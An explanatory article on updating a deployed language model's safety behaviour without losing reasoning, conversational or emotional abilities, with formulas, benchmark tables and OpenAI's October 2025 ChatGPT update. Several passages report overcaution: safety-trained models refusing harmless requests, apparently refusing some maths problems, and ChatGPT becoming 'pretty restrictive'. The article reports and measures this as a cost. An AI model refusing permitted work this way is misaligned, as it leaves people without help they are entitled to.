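# Updating the safety behaviour of a deployed language model without losing reasoning, conversational or emotional abilities

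## What is a safety-only update, and what should it leave unchanged?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token. Training means adjusting the weights. Companies that offer these models to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, keep adjusting the weights after release. Some of these adjustments concern safety, such as how the model handles a request for help with a weapon or a message from someone who wants to die.

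A safety-only update is further training of a deployed model that aims to change only its safety behaviour. Leaving its other behaviour unchanged is difficult because the weights that produce a refusal also help to produce a proof or a letter of condolence. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the drop in other abilities that safety training causes, measured against the model before that training.

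### How developers change a model after release

A developer starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next token from a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two later stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with good responses, written by people or existing models, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. This means lowering −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. For a safety-only update, the examples might be a few thousand dangerous requests, each with a well-judged reply.

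In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI combines several scores, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, and their relative weight shapes how the model behaves. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) points out two ways RL differs from SFT. RL trains on the model's own responses instead of responses from an outside source, and it can make bad responses less probable, while SFT can only imitate examples.

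Either way, the developer ends up with a new set of weights, or a new version of the model. The older version is the reference version, against which the new one is compared. Outsiders can rarely see the effect of safety training alone by comparing two versions of a live product. OpenAI, for example, tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into one updated ChatGPT model.

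Some changes that users notice involve no training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational personality by changing its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. That same month, OpenAI accidentally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a problem, and restored it on 4 February. Users could easily have mistaken this for damage to the model's reasoning. A fair comparison of two versions therefore needs the same system prompt and settings for both. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between changing the prompt and retraining the model's weights. It trains a short prefix, equal to 0.003% of the parameters of Llama-2-7B, and attaches it to every input while the weights stay frozen.

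### Why developers patch a live model

Arif and colleagues give cost as the main reason. They say major releases are expensive and come once or twice a year, leaving users in the meantime with safety gaps the developer already knows about. That interval is out of date for at least OpenAI, which released GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking in the same week of March 2026, according to its release notes.

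Urgency is probably the better reason. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to people who had used ChatGPT in the middle of acute crises, and admits a weakness in the model they were using. Its safeguards could wear thin in long conversations, so that it might correctly give a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent and, many messages later, offer an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was also preparing a change to GPT-5 for cases such as a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and plans to drive around the clock. The model should explain the danger and recommend rest. (The update of 3 October 2025, for users in distress, is the closest documented case of a safety-only update in a live product.)

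Patching a model also has a downside, because people are used to the version they have. OpenAI's help page *What to expect when models change* says that even subtle changes in how a model responds may affect people's work or how they experience a conversation.

### The aim as a constrained problem

Write H for the rate of unsafe behaviour on some set of test prompts, and C_k for the score on a protected ability k. The aim is then:

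minimise H(new), subject to C_k(new) ≥ C_k(reference) − ε_k for every protected ability k.

The margin ε_k is the largest drop in ability k that the developer will accept. If the reference version solves 80% of a set of mathematics problems and the margin is one percentage point, the new version must solve at least 79%, however much safer it is. Without the constraints, a useless model that refuses every request would count as a solution, because it never does anything unsafe.

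Some training methods have this form. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) describes an earlier one, Safe RLHF, which separates people's preferences about helpfulness from their preferences about harm and treats safety training as constrained optimisation. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) constrains the weight changes themselves. A softer alternative is to penalise change, as in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), where the RL objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial model, a measure of how far the model has moved (explained below). If the reward is large enough, training moves the model despite the penalty. The penalty also restrains movement in general, without setting a minimum level for any particular ability.

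An average can also hide a loss in one ability. *Retaining by Doing* measures forgetting as the mean drop in accuracy over tasks outside the training target. Suppose an update raises the reasoning and conversation scores by two points each and lowers the emotional-support score by four. The mean drop is zero, but the update fails if a one-point margin applies to each ability separately.

This works only once the developer has chosen the abilities to protect, a test for each and the margins. An ability left off the list has no protection. In May 2025 OpenAI's pre-launch checks covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but did not yet include its research on emotional reliance (attachment to a model at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations). The tests are also imperfect measures, and OpenAI treats its own as a proxy for usefulness. A margin of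 zero would reject many updates that had done no damage, because the same model seldom gets exactly the same score twice. A generous margin lets real damage through. The right size depends on what is at stake, since one more suicidal user in a hundred getting no referral is much more serious than one more wrong answer in a hundred on school algebra.

### What the protected abilities are

It helps to sort the abilities by how one can test them.

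Reasoning covers mathematics, code and problems that take several steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as solving complex tasks through intermediate steps, where the model receives a prompt and its context and produces a chain of thought and an answer. This is the easiest group of abilities to test, because a program can compare a number with the answer key or run code against its tests. The test set should include problems long enough that the model must carry a result from one step to the next.

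Conversational ability covers following context, keeping a suitable tone, answering harmless requests and staying coherent over a long exchange. Some of these can be tested by counting failures. For example, a tester can mention an allergy in the second message, ask for a recipe in the twentieth, and check whether the recipe avoids the allergen. Another test uses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and counts over-refusals, which are refusals or evasive answers to harmless requests. Tone needs human raters or another model as judge. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) notes that benchmarks do not always show problems of tone, relevance and flow, so a developer who protects only benchmark scores may damage these qualities without noticing.

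Emotional ability covers recognising what a person feels from what they write, responding supportively, and judging when to refer them to somebody else. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about whether the model feels anything. OpenAI's August 2025 account of ChatGPT illustrates the behaviour wanted when a person talks of self-harm. The model should acknowledge their feelings, refuse to give instructions for self-harm, and point to help such as the 988 line in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Most of this behaviour cannot be scored against an answer key. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reports work with over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries on rubrics (written scoring guides) for multi-turn conversations. When judging whether to refer, a model may miss a person at risk, or it may give a hotline number to somebody who has had a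 bad day at work. A test containing only people at risk would not detect the second mistake.

Emotional abilities are harder to separate from the target of an update than mathematics is, because an update about crises is supposed to change some emotional behaviour. The developer has to decide which emotional replies should change and which should stay as good as before. For instance, the update could target replies to suicidal intent and protect replies to ordinary grief.

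### Forgetting, and how far a model has moved

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on something new. The literature that Shenfeld and colleagues cite on it goes back to 1989, long before language models of this kind. In outline the cause is simple. Each safety example pushes the weights in whatever direction makes the desired reply more probable, and nothing in the example registers what that push does to long division. If the training set contains only safety examples, no later example pushes back. (The name is a technical one: a "catastrophic" loss can be small.)

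KL divergence measures how far the new version's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference version. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. For example, if the model can only answer or refuse a request, and the reference version answers 90% of the time and refuses 10%, the KL divergence is p ln(p/0.9) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.1), where p is the probability that the new version answers.

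| New version | Calculation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 90%, refuses 10% | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) | 0 |
| Answers 80%, refuses 20% | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) | about 0.04 |
| Answers 50%, refuses 50% | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) | about 0.51 |

In the table, a shift of 40 percentage points gives a figure more than eleven times as large as a shift of 10 does. Real replies can take far more than two forms, so developers estimate the figure from samples. The figure also depends on which version of the model comes first in the calculation. *Retaining by Doing* puts the updated model first, as the table does, while Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first, which would change the 0.51 to 0.37.

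KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is good. The table would be the same whether the request was for a nerve agent, where the update is meant to increase refusals, or for help with archery, where more refusals make the model worse. KL divergence also depends on the prompts used. A successful safety-only update would show a clear divergence on dangerous requests and very little on everything else.

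### Lost, suppressed or removed on purpose

Suppose a user writes: "Mum died on Tuesday. They had her on morphine. Did the morphine kill her?" The reference version offers sympathy, explains that at usual end-of-life doses the illness is nearly always the cause of death, and suggests that the ward staff could go through her notes. The updated version replies that it is very sorry, that every case is different and that a doctor could best answer. The user can see that the reply has got worse but can't tell what caused the change.

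One possibility is that the model has lost the ability to answer well because the update damaged its knowledge of morphine. A nursing student who worded the question like an exam question would then get an equally poor answer.

The update may also have suppressed an ability without removing it. In that case, the model still gives the student a correct explanation, and replies evasively only when a question combines a death, a drug and a grieving relative. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply that knowledge to the task. To check whether the knowledge remains, they briefly retrain the model on half of the old task's data and test it on the other half, which shares no items with the first. Practice on different facts could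 not restore lost ones, so if performance on the second half recovers, the model still had that knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a single accuracy score cannot distinguish suppression from loss. In their account, the two can occur together, with some knowledge hidden while other facts slowly erode.

A real case of suppression comes from ChatGPT. When asked for help with trajectory calculations for long-distance archery, GPT-5.2 Instant began with a long account of what it could not do, while GPT-5.3 Instant went straight to the calculation. The older reply did include the standard formula for a projectile's range further down, so the newer version did not need to learn the physics to give its more direct answer. Because OpenAI chose the example, it shows that such cases exist but not how common they were.

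Lost and suppressed abilities both count as capability regressions, because C_k measures what the model does and the bereaved user is served equally badly either way. But brief retraining, or even a different prompt, may restore a suppressed ability, whereas a lost one has to be relearned or recovered by returning to the reference version.

The remaining possibility is that the developer wanted the change. In August 2025, OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should help users think through questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" rather than answer them. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and would give teenagers no practical information about weapons, even when the question looked harmless. A historian of such attacks will find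 the model less useful, and OpenAI has accepted that. In the morphine case, a developer might decide that the model should never name the cause of a particular person's death but should still explain how hospitals use the drug. Withholding the cause would then be intended, but the new reply also omits the general explanation, which would be a fault.

The developer's stated policy distinguishes deliberate removal from accidental suppression. No experiment on the model can do this, because the behaviour, and possibly the mechanism, is the same in both cases. The developer therefore has to list the behaviours it intends to remove before training starts, and at the same time take the test items that reward them out of C_k. If it writes the list afterwards, it can present any regression as intentional.

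## How much reasoning ability does safety training cost?

Researchers have found that safety training's effect on reasoning ranges from an average loss of 39 percentage points to no loss, and that some models score higher afterwards. Much of this variation seems to come from the training data and settings, which a developer can choose.

### The formula, with an example

Let J_r be a model's average score on a set of harmless reasoning problems. The safety tax on reasoning is the change

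J_r(after) − J_r(before),

where a negative number means a loss. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, start from this difference and count the tax as zero whenever the score rises.

For example, s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, solved 91.6% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems at school and competition level. After training on one safety dataset, it solved 48.8%, a drop of 42.8 percentage points.

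*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the older idea of an "alignment tax" to Askell and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that aligned models may be weaker than unaligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the reward on people's preferences, made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

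### The tax on large reasoning models

The s1.1-32B figures come from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. s1.1-32B was made by giving an ordinary chat model, Qwen-32B-instruct, reasoning training. This raised its average score on three benchmarks by 22.6 points, but it also raised the share of harmful answers it gave to 1,000 harmful questions from 16.7% to 60.4%. Safety training was then needed to reduce the harmful answers.

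Huang and colleagues tried two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful questions. In DirectRefusal, every answer is a refusal that comes after the same short thought. In SafeChain, a larger DeepSeek model wrote a long chain of thought for each question. They used SFT to train all the weights for five epochs, without adding any ordinary tasks to the data.

| s1.1-32B (all figures in %) | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
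|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level. DirectRefusal made the model far safer than SafeChain did, but lowered its reasoning score by 30.9 points, compared with 7.1 for SafeChain. After DirectRefusal, the model reasoned worse than the ordinary chat model it had been before reasoning training.

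The pattern held on GPQA for two other 32-billion-weight models. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.2 points and that of LIMO32B by 14.6, while SafeChain lowered them by 1.0 and 8.1. In both cases, the dataset that left the model safer also reduced its reasoning more. But SafeChain's effect on LIMO32B is hard to call a trade-off, because the model's harmful answers also rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

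### The range across other experiments

Later experiments found both larger and smaller losses. Xie and colleagues trained on DirectRefusal and on STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 examples whose reasoning refers to written safety policies. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) compared refusals with and without a chain of thought on four models. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested several published datasets on models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Sun and colleagues tested RL as well as SFT. One of their RL methods was GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

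| Experiment | Model | Safety training | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | SFT, DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | SFT, STAR-1 | 57.8 | 40.7 | −17.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SFT, DirectRefusal | 68.4 | 47.0 | −21.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT, refusals without reasoning | 58.4 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
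| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT, refusals without reasoning | 73.5 | 54.4 | −19.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT, short reasoning | 73.5 | 75.3 | +1.8 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | SFT, SafeChain | 45.0 | 39.9 | −5.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | SFT, SafeChain | 76.1 | 78.7 | +2.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | 45.9 | 44.2 | −1.7 |
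| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 65.5 | 61.8 | −3.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GRPO | 73.4 | 72.5 | −0.9 |

Each average covers the experiment's own benchmarks, mostly mathematics, science and code, so even the changes are only roughly comparable.

Model size doesn't predict how much reasoning ability is lost. Zhang and colleagues trained models on refusals that contain no reasoning and found that the loss grew with size, from nothing at 7 billion weights to 2.9 points at 8 billion, 13.2 at 14 billion and 19.1 at 32 billion. Lee and colleagues found the reverse when they trained the Qwen3 family on SafeChain. The loss shrank from 5.1 points at 0.6 billion weights to 0.5 at 4 billion, and the 8-billion model improved.

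A small loss of reasoning ability may also mean that the training had very little effect on safety. The 7-billion-weight model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment kept its reasoning score, but attacks on it succeeded 63.3% of the time both before and after training. Sun and colleagues' SFT baseline at that size lowered the reasoning score by 1.6 points and raised the average safety score only from 44.0 to 49.7.

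RL seems to do less damage than the worst SFT. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that RL consistently improved both safety and reasoning, while SFT degraded reasoning. The baselines in *SAVeR²* don't support "consistently", because GRPO and PPO (an older RL method) each lost about one to four points at all three model sizes.

Safety training can also reduce reasoning ability in models that don't use long chains of thought. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* compares eight earlier methods on two ordinary chat models. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, Safe RLHF lowered Llama3-8B-Instruct's score from 75.4% to 51.7%, and W-DOOR lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 81.7% to 57.9%. Another method, MoCAN, changed neither model's score by more than half a point. With the same safety labels, one version of direct preference optimisation (DPO,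 which trains on pairs of better and worse responses) lowered Llama's score by 12.9 points and Qwen's by only 1.0. Safe RLHF also made both models more willing to answer the harmful requests in a test called HarmBench.

### Why reasoning suffers

One suspected cause is that the safety examples are unlike anything the model would write, so training on them changes its output probabilities a lot, including on mathematics. Huang and colleagues saw a hint of this in the model that lost only one point under SafeChain. It had already been trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, and a model from the same family wrote SafeChain.

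Xie and colleagues tested the idea by having s1.1-7B rewrite DirectRefusal's answers in its own words. As they raised the rewritten share of the 600 training examples from none to all, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This is fairly strong evidence, because they changed only the training data, though the rewriting may also have lengthened the short fixed thoughts. Their evidence that the loss grows with distance from the original model is weaker. They measured distance by comparing the old and new models' answers to MATH500 problems, and a model that has become bad at mathematics will answer those differently.

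Lee and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether unfamiliar safety data harms a model's reasoning. Training Qwen3-1.7B on safety data written by a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its reasoning average by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model was also the weaker reasoner, so the quality of its writing may have mattered as well as its style. The STAR-1 data was also less familiar to Qwen3-1.7B than data the model had generated itself, with a perplexity of 7.35 against 1.55 (perplexity is lower for text that a model predicts better). Yet training on STAR-1 did not reduce the model's reasoning score, which was 64.9 before training and 65.0 after, compared with 64.4 after training on its own data.

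Short chains of thought in the training data may also weaken reasoning. A reasoning model trained to answer after one fixed sentence may start to do the same with mathematics. Huang and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this, since DirectRefusal has short chains of thought and SafeChain has long ones. But Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that short reasoning is harmless and that the damage comes from leaving it out altogether. Training Qwen3-14B on refusals with an empty chain of thought cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 63.9% to 25.9%. When the refusals contained a brief check against eight categories of harm, the score stayed at 63.9%.

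Lee and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they removed the reasoning from refusals but kept it in answers to harmless requests. The reasoning average of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 67.6 to 64.1. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises the model, but say their experiment doesn't isolate this. Missing reasoning can't fully explain the losses. Every example in the R1-ACT safety dataset includes reasoning about the request and its possible harm, yet in Xie and colleagues' tests s1.1-7B lost 36.7 points after training on it, nearly as many as with DirectRefusal.

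Sun and colleagues describe the damage at the level of a single training step. Let g_s be the direction in which the weights should move to improve safety, and g_r the direction that improves reasoning. A safety step of size η then changes the reasoning score by approximately

η × (g_s · g_r),

where the dot means multiplying the two directions weight by weight and adding up the results. Take a model with only two weights, and suppose g_s = (2, −3) and g_r = (1, 2). The product is 2 × 1 + (−3) × 2 = −4, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the reasoning score by about 0.04. If the product were positive, the same safety step would improve reasoning.

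To see how much such conflicts matter, Sun and colleagues switched off the part of their method that removes them. The 7-billion-weight model then scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench, where the drop amounts to two of the 166 programs tested. These effects are modest compared with the losses from DirectRefusal. The account also doesn't explain why the two directions conflict. Unfamiliar wording and missing reasoning are both possible reasons.

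The training settings also affect how much reasoning ability a model loses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three models of 7 to 14 billion weights on the DirectRefusal dataset, both in full and with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights frozen. Full training reduced reasoning ability considerably. The adapters made the models about as safe and kept reasoning close to the original, apart from slight drops, such as on code for the 14-billion-weight model. Both methods used the same data, so the data alone can't have caused the loss from full training.

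The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain much of the disagreement between experiments. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on a 7-billion-weight model and found the best balance at 5 × 10⁻⁶; reasoning declined markedly at higher rates. Huang and colleagues used a rate ten times higher, 5 × 10⁻⁵, as did Xie and colleagues in their full training runs. This could be why Xie and colleagues saw reasoning collapse when they increased the safety examples from 100 to 600, while Zhang and colleagues saw it hold steady from 100 to 2,000. But Zhang and colleagues also used longer thoughts and added 100 harmless requests, so the rate is not the only difference.

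### Is the tax unavoidable?

Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable, at least when safety training comes after reasoning training. Wang and colleagues put this more strongly, defining the tax as a loss that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause.

If that means a visible drop in benchmark scores, it is wrong, and ordinary SFT is enough to refute it. Zhang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 1,000 refusals with short reasoning and 100 harmless requests. The success rate of attacks fell from 52.0% to 1.3%, and the reasoning average rose from 73.5 to 75.3. Methods designed to avoid the tax give similar results:

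- ThinkSafe, in which the model writes its own safety examples, cut Qwen3-4B's harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%, while its reasoning average went from 74.5 to 77.2.
- SAVeR², the RL method of Sun and colleagues, raised the average safety score of a 14-billion-weight model from 65.8 to 94.3, and its average on general tasks from 73.4 to 73.8.
- Null-space training, which blocks weight changes that would affect ordinary inputs, left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score at 82.0%, against 81.7% before, and cut successful attacks on HarmBench from 13.8% to 0.5%.

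These averages hide some losses. SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-weight model's general average by only 0.7 points, but the number of LiveCodeBench problems the model solved fell from 66 to 56 out of 166. If the largest acceptable loss were one point, this update would pass on the general average and fail on code. Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the tax, but their proof covers only the first-order effect of each step. They bound the remaining effect, and that bound grows with the number and size of the steps.

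Some of the gains may also come from extra training on mathematics and code, which Sun and colleagues included alongside the safety data. Safety training may still reduce reasoning ability, with this extra training making up the loss. The updated model may therefore match the original but reason less well than it would have after the same extra training without the safety data. A developer comparing an update with the reference version can accept this, since users lose nothing they had.

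A weaker claim is that every safety update reduces reasoning ability slightly, if one measures finely enough. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view, noting that earlier attempts to reduce the loss still left a small one. Benchmarks the size of AIME24 can't settle the question. AIME24 has 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score on one run by 3.3 points.

### Worse reasoning, shorter answers or refusals?

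A lower score doesn't always mean worse reasoning, because the scoring procedure alone can change the result a lot. Xie and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solves 19.2% of MATH500, while the null-space paper reports 74.8% for the same model on MATH, the collection from which MATH500 comes. Most of this gap must come from how the two teams prompted the model and marked its answers.

The limit on response length is one likely source of error in these scores. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for the chain of thought and the answer together, and a model that runs out before answering gets no credit. This may be why s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, scored only 28.7% on the general test MMLU-Pro before any safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 57.4%. Under such a limit, training that changes how long a model thinks will change its score even if its reasoning is just as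 good.

Gains in score can be misleading too. In Lee and colleagues' tests, all six kinds of safety training raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA, by 7 to 11 points. One of them was DirectRefusal, and training on a thousand short refusals can't have made the model better at physics. The original model was probably losing marks because of the length or format of its answers. Without GPQA, the ThinkSafe version averages 84.7 and the original 84.5.

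Refusals can lower a reasoning score too. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered only 49.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 100%. Xie and colleagues also found that the old and new answers to MATH500 problems had few words in common, which they attribute to the retrained models repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question". If their explanation is right, the model was refusing some mathematics problems.

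Qwen3-14B's collapse on code looks different. After training on refusals without reasoning, the model wrongly refused only 4.0% of harmless requests, and its score on AIME24, a competition mathematics test, stayed at 80.8%. A general loss of reasoning would very likely have lowered that score too. The model may instead have begun to skip its chain of thought on programming tasks, which would mean the ability was suppressed rather than lost. A developer could check by writing the first words of the chain of thought for the model and scoring it on code again.

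Measurements of safety are also uncertain. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares a judge of harmful content with a judge of refusals and finds that they disagree, because a model can answer safely without refusing. Results also vary between benchmarks. After training on R1-ACT, s1.1-7B gave safe answers to 98.4% of the prompts on three safety benchmarks but harmful answers to 40.0% of the questions on a fourth, BeaverTails. It is therefore unclear whether the model became safe in exchange for the 36.7 points it lost.

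All but one of the models in these experiments have 32 billion weights or fewer, and none is a live product. Sun and colleagues used SAVeR² to train the largest, DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on knowledge, and a model could do well on it without the long chains of thought that DirectRefusal damaged in smaller models.

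## What happens to conversation and emotional support when safety is tightened?

Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests, and researchers have measured this repeatedly in small open models. There is much less evidence on emotional support. In October 2025, OpenAI sharply reduced the replies it considered unsafe in ChatGPT's conversations with distressed people, but it published no measure of how well the new version comforted them. User complaints provide some evidence, but they are hard to interpret because users sometimes want back the behaviour that a developer set out to remove.

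### The ChatGPT update of 3 October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The update was meant to improve replies to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, who may harm themselves, or who rely on the model emotionally.

OpenAI began by writing detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies. Each one describes the signs of a particular kind of conversation and what good and bad replies look like. The guide on emotional reliance, for instance, distinguishes it from healthy engagement. After outside experts reviewed its definitions, OpenAI trained the model further and kept measuring the results. Because OpenAI used the taxonomies to both train and score the model, a high score means that the model follows OpenAI's policy, but not necessarily that the policy is good for users.

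More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies to prompts about mental health, and others analysed or rated different models' replies, or advised on the approach.

OpenAI's sample replies suggest that it wanted the model to stay warm. When a user says they like talking to AIs more than real people, the new version thanks them, says it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it, and asks what makes these conversations easier. When a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the model says that nothing outside them can do this, offers exercises to calm the panic, and suggests talking to a professional or somebody they trust. OpenAI picked these examples, so they show the intended style and not necessarily the usual one.

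OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the October version with the reference version of 15 August. Each score is the share of replies that language models judged not to break OpenAI's policy.

| Category | August | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +0.653 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +0.469 |
| Sexual content, exploitative | 0.785 | 0.910 | +0.125 |
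| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | +0.085 |
| Non-violent crime | 0.720 | 0.800 | +0.080 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | +0.059 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 | +0.053 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 | +0.053 |
| Sexual content, minors | 0.906 | 0.959 | +0.053 |
| Violent crime | 0.782 | 0.834 | +0.052 |
| Personal data | 0.876 | 0.908 | +0.032 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 | +0.011 |
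| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | −0.008 |

The two largest gains are in the categories for which OpenAI had just built new tests. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The August version was therefore likely to score low, and a different model with different weaknesses might have scored somewhat higher without any safety training. But the choice of cases alone can't explain a rise from 0.273 to 0.926.

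The update was about distress, but the model also became less likely to break policy on exploitative sexual content, crime and personal data, though these gains were smaller. OpenAI may have included other safety training in the same version. Or the training on distress may have made the model more cautious in general, in which case it probably also became more cautious with harmless requests.

OpenAI also estimated the change in live traffic and asked clinicians to compare about 1,800 replies.

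| | Psychosis, mania | Self-harm, suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies, rated by clinicians | 39% (677 replies) | 52% (630) | 42% (507) |

The figures for live traffic are relative to the August version, but training may not explain all of the change. Around the same time, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The clinicians compared the new version with GPT-4o, an older model, so some of the improvement they saw may have arrived with GPT-5 in August. Two clinicians also agreed on whether a reply was desirable in only 71% to 77% of cases.

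### What OpenAI did not measure

The addendum includes one test of a general ability, SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. Accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44, and the hallucination rate (how often the model made up an answer) rose from 0.49 to 0.52. With that many questions, chance would seldom produce a three-point gap, so the rise in hallucinations is probably real, though small. The addendum does not link it to the safety training in particular.

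OpenAI published no separate score for warmth, ordinary conversation or reasoning, and it didn't report over-refusal. The safety scores can't substitute for these, because the measure behind them, "not_unsafe", checks only that a reply contains nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. A reply could pass without being supportive, for example by politely refusing to discuss grief. In its blog post, OpenAI describes what appear to be the same results as the share of replies "compliant with our desired behavior", which sounds like a higher standard than the one it measured.

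This matters because almost all ChatGPT messages are outside the categories the update targets. The three categories in the table make up at most 0.09% of messages. If the update made replies slightly worse in 1% of the remaining messages, for example by offering a hotline to someone who was merely tired, it would worsen about eleven replies for every message it was meant to help. The update could still be worth it, since one missed suicide risk is far more serious than eleven tactless replies, but a developer would need to measure both to know.

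The best evidence that tighter safety made ChatGPT worse for users comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 14 October, eleven days after the update, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025). He accepted that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. His post gives no figures and doesn't single out the October update, so it can't show how much of the decline that update caused.

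### Over-refusal

Refusal of harmless requests is the easiest conversational side effect to measure. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train three open base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models refused over 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest refused 75%. The refusal rate for harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to eliminate jobs at a company, also rose, to more than 20%.

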